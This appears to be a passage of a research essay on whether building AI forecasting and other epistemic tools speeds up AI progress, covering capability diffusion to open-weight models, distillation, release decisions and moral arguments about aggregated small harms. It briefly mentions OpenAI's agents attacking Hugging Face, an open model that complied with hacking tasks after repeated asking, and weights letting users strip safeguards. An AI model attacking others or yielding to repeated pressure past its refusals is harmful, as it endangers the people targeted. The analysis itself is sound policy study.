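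Some people who work on epistemic AI hope that showing it can work will attract investment. In his 2024 piece for Forethought, Finnveden distinguishes direct work, which improves AI's epistemic abilities or how people use them, from an indirect strategy. The indirect strategy is to show, through demonstrations, tests and arguments, that powerful epistemic AI will soon be possible, so that others invest in it and prepare for it.

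Frontier developers and governments are his main audience. He expects them to have a large advantage in building epistemic tools once AI can do most human work, because they will have access to the best models. He especially wants their decisions to be well informed, and would like them to be impressed as early as possible. A demonstration might also make other people worry that AI companies will understand the world much better than everyone else, and lead them to demand more openness from these companies.

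Finnveden sees practical advantages in the indirect strategy. It is easy to measure whether a demonstration works. It also doesn't matter much if its methods are useless for later models or if a richer company soon overtakes the team, because the demonstration can still "wake people up". If a frontier developer made the team's product obsolete, that could be a sign of success for the indirect strategy, though many builders of safety tools would be disappointed by it.

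Finnveden is only moderately enthusiastic, though, because he doubts that a demonstration in one field convinces many people. They may go by a general impression of how clever AI is, or by how fast it is changing the world. For example, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, on the blog Telling the Future, gives AI's progress in mathematics as one reason for coming round to AI forecasters. It is not a neutral source, because its author has been working with the forecasting company Preseen. Since Finnveden wrote, xAI and Google DeepMind have entered ForecastBench, which is the kind of interest he hoped for, but they may have been interested in forecasting already.

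The indirect strategy conflicts with the coming-anyway reply. If frontier developers would have invested in forecasting at the same time anyway, the demonstration achieved nothing through them. If it persuaded them to invest, it changed when the capability arrives, and premise 3 of the reply is false for that project. A team can't consistently tell funders that it will persuade developers to invest while telling critics that it has no influence on what developers do.

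Finnveden doesn't make this mistake, because he argues from differential development and advises against projects that companies already have huge incentives to pursue, such as better general agents. This suggests that the team with the two audiences can avoid the mistake too, by admitting that it causes investment and arguing that the investment is specific to epistemic uses, so the general speed-up is still negligible.

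### Does the investment stay in epistemic AI?

An early test came in July 2026, when Thinking Machines released an open-weight model trained for a wide range of tasks, including programming. Mantic's article had appeared on the company's website four months earlier. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* describes using reinforcement learning on a large collection of real-world questions with known outcomes to make the model's probabilities more accurate. The announcement mentions that specially trained forecasters had recently outperformed frontier models, but it doesn't credit Mantic or anyone else with the idea, so a link to Mantic's work is only plausible. Still, forecasting had become part of how one company trained a general model, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was already training more powerful successors.

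The results give some support to the way out. Without web search, Inkling scored 61.1 on ForecastBench's 100-point index, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and well above Claude Opus 4.8's 54.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling answered 29.7% correctly and Gemini 44.7%. So Inkling matched a much stronger model at forecasting but not at difficult reasoning, as one would expect if the training mainly improved its calibration. The company ran the forecasting tests itself, on a slightly different version of the model from the one it released. It also didn't publish scores for a version trained without the forecasting questions, so it's unclear how much those questions contributed.

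In November 2026 Mantic published a second result with its new investor, Thinking Machines. *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes a forecaster made from a small version of Inkling's successor. On 200 numerical questions it was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost. Much of what Mantic built for it, such as a searchable copy of Wikipedia as it stood on any past date and a system that generated 45,000 questions from the news, has few other uses.

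Other parts of the work are less specific to forecasting. Mantic trained the model with Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines sells for adapting AI models to any purpose, so money spent on forecasting also helps pay for general training tools. Mantic also had to deal with rewards that depend partly on luck. In one of its simulations, an overconfident forecast scored higher than a well-calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast did better on average. To reduce this noise, Mantic rewarded the model partly for its score on the actual outcome and partly for the score it could expect if a panel of frontier models was right. Developers could try something similar wherever an AI system learns from uncertain outcomes.

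A bigger problem for the way out is that waiting for better general models may be the easiest way to get better forecasts. Astral Codex Ten estimates that plain ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialists. A government impressed by AI forecasts could sensibly spend its money on access to the best general models, or on data centres to train its own. A forecasting company also passes part of its income to frontier developers when it pays to use their models.

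Investment can also stay within epistemic AI without serving Finnveden's purpose. Mantic demonstrated its new forecaster by making 100,000 forecasts of the revenue and earnings of large American companies under 50 political and economic scenarios. These forecasts are useful to investors but do little to help governments or frontier developers decide whether a new AI system is safe to release.

A team has some control over where the money goes, because it chooses what to demonstrate and to whom. If it shows a ministry how to get better forecasts from a model the ministry already pays for, investors may never hear about it, and the ministry learns that it can do more with the AI it has. A public leaderboard reaches many more people, including rival developers. A team has the least control over where the money goes when it wants to impress frontier developers with a new method of training judgement,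 since the more impressive the method is, the more likely they are to try it on everything else.

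## When the frontier already has it: diffusion to other developers

The coming-anyway reply is strongest when a frontier developer already has the capability, because building it again can't make it arrive sooner. Suppose OpenAI has an excellent policy analyst inside a closed product, and a safety group publishes the code of an equally good one. Premises 1 and 2 are beyond dispute, but premise 3 fails if the code helps developers behind OpenAI catch up sooner.

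### Arrival and spread

A capability's arrival date is when the first developer gets it. Its spread date is when some wider group gets it too, such as the first developer's competitors or anyone who can rent a few chips. The threshold date is an arrival date because it depends on the most capable AI in the world. Publishing an equivalent of an existing tool can bring the spread date forward by months without changing the arrival date.

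An AI that could escape its makers' control, or automate the research that produces its successor, is dangerous as soon as one company has it. The risk of misuse depends mostly on how widely the capability spreads. Criminals can pay for a closed product, but its developer can monitor and ban them. Nobody can do that once the criminals run a comparable model on their own machines. Competitive pressure also grows as the capability spreads, since a company with a unique product has less reason to hurry. The risk of losing control can depend on when the first developer gets the capability or on when others do, because later developers may be less careful than the first.

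Followers get the capability once they know the method and have a model good enough to use it, so publishing the method moves the spread date only if their models would be ready before they worked out the method themselves. Say a frontier developer launches its policy analyst in January, and the followers' models will be good enough in May. If they would have worked out the method by March anyway, publishing it in February leaves the spread date in May. If they would have needed until September, publication moves the spread date from September to May.

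### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models give the best measure of how long capabilities take to spread. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated for Epoch AI in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the closed frontier as not significantly better if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and when they required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

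The true lag may be longer still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Frontier developers also don't release all their best models.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also runs longer tests in simulated company networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven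 months older. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and the simulated networks have nobody defending them. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed systems before attackers get something similar without safeguards. That time is already running out for some attacks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which an open-weight model built working browser exploits for about $1,000 each.

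More recent estimates disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the general lag could grow to nine months, as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and American ones get better at stopping others from copying their models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter lag on another index. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a closed one released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

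A lag measured on release day can therefore be much shorter than the wait for a particular capability. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a test of machine-learning tasks. The model that did so, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was only 71 days behind on Raschka's measure because it was as good as a newer closed model.

None of these estimates is about epistemic tools, but there is one rough comparison for forecasting. Inkling, the open-weight model that matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on ForecastBench, came out about five months after Gemini. The lag is longer if an earlier closed model did equally well.

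### How methods reach other developers

Much of the lag comes from a shortage of chips and money, which no publication can fix. Know-how spreads more easily. Developers read each other's papers, reuse each other's code and datasets, train models on the outputs of better ones (distillation), and hire each other's staff. Geoffrey Irving, for example, took his experience of RLHF from OpenAI to DeepMind. Even a safety group that publishes nothing can lose an engineer to a company that wants to know what the group learned.

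Two projects from early 2025 show how quickly outsiders can combine these channels. One copied a product's scaffolding and the other copied a model's skill.

OpenAI launched Deep Research, its tool for writing reports from web searches, at the start of February 2025, and Hugging Face immediately gave itself 24 hours to reproduce it. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) reports how the copy did on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps and usually a web search. One question asks which fruits in a certain painting were on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner that the system must first identify. On the public part of the test, OpenAI's product answered 67.36% of the questions correctly and Hugging Face's copy 55.15%. The best earlier open system scored about 46%, and GPT-4 without scaffolding less than 7%.

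Hugging Face could work so fast because others had published most of the parts. It took the web browser and the file reader from Magentic-One, an agent released by Microsoft. It also took an idea from a 2024 paper, which was to let the agent write its actions as short programs. This made a large difference to the score, which fell to 33% when Hugging Face went back to the standard format.

Hugging Face had not copied the underlying model, though. Users of the public demo posted error messages from OpenAI's service, and Hugging Face listed a switch to open models as future work. That September, Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for this kind of research. McConnon's *Deep research on a dime* relays the developers' claim that Tongyi DeepResearch was faster and cheaper than other such agents. So anyone willing to rent OpenAI's model could have a rough copy of the agent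 within days, but running everything themselves meant waiting about seven months for Alibaba's model.

If a safety group had published its own version that week, it would hardly have changed when other developers got the capability. The Decoder lists three other open versions that developers built at about the same time. The "coming anyway" reply can therefore be right about spread as well as arrival, at least for scaffolding that outsiders can guess from watching the product. The earlier contributions are harder to excuse, because publishing a good general-purpose agent tool lets developers copy future products sooner.

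### A reasoning model from 1,000 examples

In the other project, *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and any question that either of two ordinary models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496 they picked 1,000, spread over 50 subjects and favouring those with long reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to imitate these examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $20 at $3 per chip per hour. That excludes the cost of earlier experiments and the far greater cost of making Qwen and Gemini.

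They also controlled how long the model thought. If it went on too long, their software cut it off. If it stopped too early, the software added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work and correct a mistake.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Easier competition mathematics (MATH500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before the training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
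| s1-32B | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher | 60.0% | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

The new model, s1-32B, beat o1-preview at mathematics less than five months after OpenAI released o1-preview. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, s1-32B came within one problem of its teacher model but was still well behind o1. In science, it was 14 percentage points behind o1-preview.

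So few examples can't have taught the model much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the original model already had a latent ability to reason. Two findings from Muennighoff and colleagues fit this explanation. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over the chosen 1,000, and only 53.6% of the solutions in those 1,000 were correct. The examples seem to have taught the model to work at length, using knowledge it already had.

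Wu (2025) found in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that s1 seemed to do better the longer it thought, as o1 does, largely because cutting it off made it do worse. By contrast, models trained by reinforcement learning learn to use extra time to exceed their earlier best. Adding "Wait" raised s1's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 56.7%, or two more problems, and further repetitions stopped helping. Muennighoff and colleagues gained much of o1-preview's mathematical skill through imitation, but not the process that lets OpenAI keep improving it.

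The troubling part for a safety group is that the reasoning Gemini's service showed users was enough to train s1, even though Google had published neither the model's weights nor its training method. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that an improved version, s1.1, learned from DeepSeek-R1 instead. Google could stop showing Gemini's reasoning, but nobody can recall DeepSeek-R1's weights, which are already public.

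Frontier developers now guard their outputs more closely. Tom's Hardware reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and that hidden reasoning is reportedly causing trouble for DeepSeek. Copying may also work less well for the hardest skills. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 and found that it was the best open-weight model at hacking but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason.

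### Less room to slow down

A shorter lag can also make the next capability arrive sooner. A developer that is four months ahead can spend three of them testing a new model for dangerous behaviour and still release it first. If publications help its rivals cut that lead to two months, it has to skip some of the tests or accept second place. The leader may therefore move faster even though it already had the published method. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or a few months, roughly as long as the lead over open-weight models, so changing that lead by a month could matter to a company deciding whether to pause again.

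Much of the pressure is commercial. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. If these models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, frontier developers may lose their profit margins. In AISI's simulated attacks, a run that cost about $85 with Claude Opus cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, so the share elsewhere is probably much lower.

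Lower margins could also slow the frontier, because they leave less money for the next training run. Which effect is larger depends on investors. If they will cover losses for market share, competition will speed up development, but if they lose patience, the leaders may have to cut back.

A company deciding whether to pause probably looks first at its closed competitors rather than at open-weight models. On Epoch AI's index, the best models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between February and April 2026 were within about three points of each other, while open-weight models trailed the frontier by eight on average. Closed competitors also read published papers, so a publication can shorten the leader's head start over them too.

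One epistemic project usually has a small effect. If the leader already uses a training method that would make everyone else's models 1% more efficient to train, sharing it would shorten a four-month lead by about 1.4 days on the earlier estimate, which wouldn't lead any company to cancel a safety test. Scaffolding for election forecasts would have even less effect, but a method as valuable as training models to reason could shorten the lead by weeks.

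### The case for wide access

So far earlier spread has counted as a drawback, but for epistemic tools it is often the purpose of the project. If only one company has an AI that can predict how legislators, courts and competitors will act, that company has an advantage over everyone who is supposed to hold it to account. A regulator that gets an equally good tool six months later has spent those months negotiating with a better-informed company. People who fear that AI will concentrate power may therefore consider a long lag more dangerous than a short one.

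Open weights have practical advantages for such users. AISI lists several, including that an organisation can run the model without sending data to its developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw the model. These advantages matter a lot to a ministry that wants advice about regulating that developer.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave defenders of openness a good example. Hugging Face first asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, as @IT recounts, so it defended itself with an open-weight GLM model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics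 in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

That objection is strong for hacking, where an attacker needs to find only one unprotected hospital. It is much weaker for a tool that checks whether a minister's statistics are right. Few people could do serious harm with such a tool, and it does more good as more people use it. A research assistant that can plan laboratory work is closer to the hacking case. A builder who expects wide access to do more good than harm should defend the project on those grounds.

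### What a builder can release

Builders can choose how much of a tool to give away:

| What they release | What others can do with it | What the builder still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a service | Use it, and train other models on its answers | Who uses it, what they see, and whether it stays available |
| Code | Run the tool with other models and reuse its parts | Later versions |
| Data | Train and test their own models | Later additions |
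| Weights | Run, modify and copy the model, and remove its safeguards | Almost nothing |

Offering the tool as a service leaves the builder with the most control, although s1 shows that others can still copy a skill from it. Hiding the model's reasoning makes copying harder, but it makes the tool less useful to people who want to check an argument. One compromise is to show the sources and the main steps without the full reasoning.

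The effect of releasing scaffolding code depends on which models it works with. If it works only with closed frontier models, their developers can still monitor its users. Once an open-weight model is good enough to use with it, the code becomes harder to control, so a release that is safe this year may be riskier next year. Data can also have effects beyond the original tool, since a developer can train a general model on it.

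Releasing weights needs the most caution because nobody can recall them. In AISI's tests of open-weight models, refusals were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked a few more times. Some developers attach restrictive licences. Alibaba, for example, limits commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model but not of a much smaller version. Licences won't stop criminals, though they may stop a large company from selling a copied forecaster.

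Builders can also choose when to publish. A group could offer its forecaster to ministries as a service straight away and release the code four months later. If open equivalents would have appeared by then, the delayed release hardly changes the spread date, and the ministries have had the tool in the meantime. Waiting doesn't help in the same way with a tool that nobody else is building, because its release would still bring the spread date forward, perhaps by years. For a tool like that, the group has to decide whether it wants other developers to have it at all.

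## When everyone reasons this way: adding up small contributions

A group that decides what to release usually considers only its own effect on AI progress. Dozens of other groups face the same decision and can use the same excuse, that the capabilities are coming anyway. Besides claiming that early gains compound, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* briefly objects that this reasoning is "dangerous decision theory", because if every safety researcher relied on it, "their marginal accelerations would quickly add up".

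The post doesn't explain how small contributions would add up. If a hundred teams each bring the threshold date forward by a day, together they bring it forward by a hundred days, and a team makes a mistake only if it treats its own day as zero. But suppose the hundred teams are all about to publish the same method. Each can correctly calculate that its own effect is close to zero, even though the method would stay unknown if they all held back, so more accurate calculations wouldn't help.

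### A hundred small effects

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a plate of a hundred baked beans. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch. A week later, the bandits return, and each takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), even though the villagers go just as hungry as they did after the first raid.

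Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, even if the fraction is too small to notice. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, also describes what he called a size illusion. People see, correctly, that their donation won't end a famine, and then wrongly conclude that it won't help anyone. A builder of AI tools can make the same mistake by going from "my team can't noticeably change when powerful AI arrives" to "my team does no harm".

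In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) includes ignoring tiny effects and ignoring tiny chances among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If every component of every reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe each day, it won't be many days before one happens.

The central estimate for a ten-person forecasting team was a speed-up of 17 minutes, so a hundred such teams would bring the threshold date forward by about 28 hours. Each team can ask whether its own tool is worth 17 minutes without knowing about the other ninety-nine. If every tool is, then all the tools together are worth the 28 hours, so adding up the harm doesn't by itself show that anyone should stop. This assumes that the benefits add up too. The hundredth election forecaster probably helps governments much less than the first did, but it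 may speed up AI just as much, so a team should count only the benefit its tool adds to that of existing tools.

### Whether a lost day does any harm

A team could accept this arithmetic and still doubt that one day more or less matters to anyone. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) discusses a similar doubt about buying a factory-farmed chicken. The shop doesn't change its order after every sale, but some number of sales must make it order more. If it orders another hundred chickens after every hundred sales, a shopper has a one in a hundred chance of triggering an order for a hundred. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) gives the expected effect of buying one chicken as 1/N × N, or one more chicken ordered.

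The same reasoning works for a lost day. Suppose a crucial safety method is equally likely to be ready on any day from five years before the threshold date to five years after it. Bringing the threshold date forward by one day then has about a 1 in 3,650 chance of making the method late. If a hundred teams each bring it forward by a day, the chance is a hundred times as large, or about 2.7%.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) replies that one person's expected effect can be much smaller than the average effect. His example is Richard, who makes paper T-shirts in his basement. He always prints 20,000 a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000, but there is virtually no chance that any given customer will take sales past that number. Someone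 who knows this can expect that buying a T-shirt will have almost no effect on how many Richard prints.

If everyone knew that the safety method would be ready two years early, losing a day, or even a hundred, would be harmless in the same way. But Richard's customers have years of sales figures, whereas nobody knows when a safety method will be ready or when AI will reach the threshold. A team therefore can't assume that its day falls inside a buffer, and Kagan's calculation is the better guide.

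Another objection is that some collective harms may have no trigger. Julia Nefsky, a philosopher who works on "collective impact" (Nefsky 2016, *Featured Philosop-her*), has pressed this point against Kagan. In one of Kagan's own examples, thousands of factories gradually darken the sky, although no single particle changes what anyone sees. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) answers that such descriptions must be wrong somewhere, because either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one.

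The threshold date mostly avoids this dispute, since a date can move by a minute whether or not anyone notices. Competitive pressure is more like the darkening sky. A hundred publications together might persuade a developer to skip a safety test, even if perhaps no single one would.

Nefsky describes two ways to deal with such cases. One is to show that each act does, or at least might, make a difference. The other is to accept that it doesn't and look for a different reason to act. She has since argued that people can help bring something about without making a difference to it, provided that it might not happen because too few people do their part. On this view, a team can have a reason not to add to the pressure even if its restraint changes nothing. But that reason is hard to weigh against the benefits of a useful tool because it isn't quantified.

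### When any one team is redundant

The race model, which gave the average delay from removing one team, also works for a group. If n teams are each looking for a method and find it at a rate of r a year, then removing k of them at the start delays the discovery by

1/((n − k)r) − 1/(nr) = k/(n(n − k)r)

With ten teams and r = 0.5, the delays are:

| Number of teams that never start | Average delay | Delay from adding up single removals |
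|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 days | 8 days |
| 2 | 18 days | 16 days |
| 5 | 73 days | 41 days |
| 9 | 1.8 years | 73 days |

If all ten stay out, nobody finds the method at all, although adding up ten single removals gives a delay of only 81 days.

The joint delay is larger because each team that leaves makes the remaining ones harder to replace. The first departure delays the method by 8 days, the second adds 10 and the fifth adds 24. In general, when k of n teams leave, the joint delay is (n − 1)/(n − k) times the sum of the delays each would cause by leaving alone. If nine teams out of a hundred stay out, they delay the method by 17 hours, while adding up their separate effects gives 16. Simple addition is therefore accurate enough when a small share of the teams hold back, but badly wrong when most do.

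The effort formula gives a milder version of the same result. With λ at 0.5, adding up the effects of small removals suggests that losing half the field would slow progress by 25%, while applying the formula to the whole loss at once gives 29%.

The right figure depends on who is deciding. A team that controls only its own plans should use 8 days, because the other nine will go ahead whatever it does. A foundation that pays for five of the ten teams, and is deciding whether to support this kind of work at all, should use 73 days. If it estimates each team's effect separately and adds up the results, it will get 41 days and underestimate its influence by almost half. All these figures are delays to one method, and the threshold date would move by much less.

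### Each team right, all of them wrong

In 1984 Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does none by itself. He imagined two men shooting him at the same moment. Either shot would have killed him, so neither man made any difference to whether he died. By Parfit's standard, a hundred teams that publish the same harmful method all act wrongly, even if no single team changes the outcome. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Eggleston's objection that this view commits Parfit to saying that mere participation can matter morally.

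Four years later Parfit gave up the idea, writing in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that a group could act wrongly, because its members could have done better together, even if each member acted rightly given what the others were doing. Likewise, in the dispute about acceleration, the coming-anyway reply can be correct for each team that gives it even if its critics are correct about the teams as a group.

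The draft also limits the excuse. Suppose each gunman fired only because the two had agreed to shoot. By the time they fired, neither shot made a difference, but each man had already done wrong by making the agreement, because it made the other likely to shoot. Safety groups can get into a similar position without any agreement. If each of two groups publishes a method because it expects the other to, both predictions come true. But the method was not coming anyway, and both groups might have held back if they had talked first.

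Parfit also notes that if holding back has no downside, and there is any chance that enough others will do the same, each person should hold back, because it can't make the outcome worse and might make it better. But withholding an AI tool usually has a downside, because the people who would use it have to do without it.

Suppose that two teams have each built a tool worth 2 units to its users. Both tools contain the same method, which does 6 units of harm once anyone has published it:

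| | Team B publishes | Team B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A publishes** | −2 | −4 |
| **Team A withholds** | −4 | 0 |

The best outcome is for A and B both to withhold. But if B is going to publish, A does better by publishing too, since withholding would deprive people of a tool without keeping the method secret. Parfit compares the outcome where both publish to standing on the lower of two peaks, because either person would make things worse by changing course alone, although they could do better by changing together.

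Team A should withhold if there is more than a one in three chance that Team B will. Withholding is harder to justify with more teams. With ten such tools and a method that does 30 units of harm, withholding is better only if each of the other nine teams is at least 74% likely to withhold, assuming they decide independently. Safety groups that know one another and share funders might reach that level of trust. But if even one of the ten is a company that doesn't share their worries and will publish anyway, the other nine give up their tools without preventing the harm.

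Whether the others have already acted also matters. In another of Parfit's examples, people each add a pint of water to a cart for thirsty men in the desert, and someone who arrives when the cart is full has no reason to add another. A team that finds the method already in print is in much the same position, because publishing it again would reveal nothing new. But if the team only expects others to publish the method, it might be wrong.

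### The least worried team decides

When several teams can each release the same thing, the least worried team decides for all of them. This is the unilateralist's curse, which led Cotra to run her survey. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed it in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

The curse can be strong even if every team is honest and fairly well informed. Suppose that publishing a method would do one unit of harm on balance, and that each team's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. Any one team then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be good. With ten independent teams, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 82%. If the teams averaged their estimates and all acted on the average, the chance of publication would be less than 0.1%.

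Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. People can discuss the decision and pool their evidence. If they can't talk, each can demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or defer to whatever the group would decide. These remedies work less well when people's errors aren't independent. Safety researchers read the same arguments and may share the same blind spots, which pooling their judgments wouldn't correct.

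The curse also makes the reply that a capability is "coming anyway" true more often. A team that correctly sees the harm and holds back still faces a 79% chance that one of the other nine will publish. It would be right to say the method is coming anyway, but only because another team is likely to misjudge the harm. The team would do better to explain to the others why it held back than to publish first.

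### Jobs that someone else would take

Another of Glover's examples is a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. An applicant might think it would be better if nobody did such work, but that turning down the job would achieve nothing because someone else would take it. Glover accepted that an act which really makes no difference isn't wrong. He also recognised that people who believed this would use it in poor arguments to justify all sorts of bad behaviour, and he discussed whether to keep the principle secret.

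An organisation that gives public career advice can't keep its principles secret. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, made replaceability an important part of its early advice. By this reasoning, if the next-best applicant would do a job almost as well, whoever takes it adds only the small difference between their work and that applicant's. This made becoming a doctor look less good, and working in a harmful industry and giving away the salary look less bad.

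80,000 Hours told its readers in 2015 that replaceability mattered less than it had previously suggested. An employer may leave a post empty if it can't find someone good enough, or hire more people if it gets more good applicants. The person who would otherwise have taken the job also does something else, which may be valuable. 80,000 Hours later advised against taking a seriously harmful job in the vast majority of cases, even when the good it would make possible seems to outweigh the harm.

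A standard model of the labour market shows why replacement is usually partial. Suppose a 1% rise in pay makes employers want 1% fewer researchers and attracts 1% more applicants. When one researcher leaves the market, pay rises slightly and employment falls by half a researcher. If a hundred leave, it falls by about fifty. "Someone else would take the job" is then true for about half of those who leave, and the remaining losses add up, as the beans do in Glover's example.

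Research projects are often harder to replace than employees. A company that loses an engineer can advertise the vacancy, but when a safety group decides not to look for a new training method, nobody advertises for another team to look for it.

### Sharing out credit and blame

If three teams publish the same method at once, each can say that its own paper made no difference, and nobody seems to be responsible for the result. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the participants. Each participant's share, now called its Shapley value, is the amount it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every possible order of joining. In 2019 Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, recommended Shapley values to people who try to do as much good as they can, as an improvement on counterfactual estimates.

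Suppose the method brings the threshold date forward by 12 hours if at least one of the three teams publishes it. The teams can join in six orders. Whichever team comes first adds 12 hours and the other two add nothing. Each team comes first in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 12 × 2/6, or 4 hours. The three values add up to 12 hours, whereas the three counterfactual effects add up to zero.

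Counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total effect. If one team's method and another team's dataset are useless without each other, each team can claim the whole 12 hours. Their Shapley values are 6 hours each, which add up to the actual total, so a funder can use Shapley values to compare past grants without counting the same effect twice.

Shapley values are a poor guide to what a team should do next, because using them this way repeats the first of Parfit's five mistakes, the Share-of-the-Total View. In one of his examples, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred miners. Five people are available, and one of them could go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If all five go to the platform, each has a Shapley value of 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without the fifth, so someone who follows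 the Shapley values and joins them lets ten people die.

Counting shares can also lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose only four people are available and the lift needs all of them, so each has a share of 25 lives. Judged by shares, one of them should leave if they could save fifty lives elsewhere, but then all hundred miners would die. In both cases, the decision should depend on what would happen if this person acted differently, not on their share of the total.

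For the three teams with the same method, acting on Shapley values would work only if they all did it. If each decided that its tool wasn't worth 4 hours of acceleration and held back, together they would avoid the full 12. If only one did so, it would give up its tool and the method would still come out on the same day.

### Are safety researchers too few to matter?

Safety-minded builders can also answer the aggregation critique by accepting that their effects add up but arguing that the total is still small, because there are so few of them. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* tests this by estimating the combined effect of all safety researchers.

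The estimate multiplies three numbers. A is safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which the commenter puts at 1% or 10% depending on the definition. B is how useful their work is to capabilities, using the same 10% guess as for the forecasting team. C is the harm of speeding up AI by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, which the commenter puts at 10. The product is between 0.01 and 0.1, so the acceleration cancels 1–10% of the value of the safety work.

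The commenter thinks even this estimate is too high. Research on capabilities may account for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer, since better chips and experience with products also matter. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 1%. Caution also has drawbacks. If safety researchers avoided 30% of possible topics altogether, the commenter expects they would lose at least two to four times as much as if they scaled everything down, because the work would crowd into the remaining topics.

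The conclusion depends heavily on B. If safety researchers speed up AI as much as anyone else does, the harm rises to 10–100% of the value of their work. The commenter says some people put B at 10 for good safety research, which would make the harm one to ten times the benefit. C is as much a value judgement as a measurement, and someone who expects time near the threshold to be especially valuable might set it higher.

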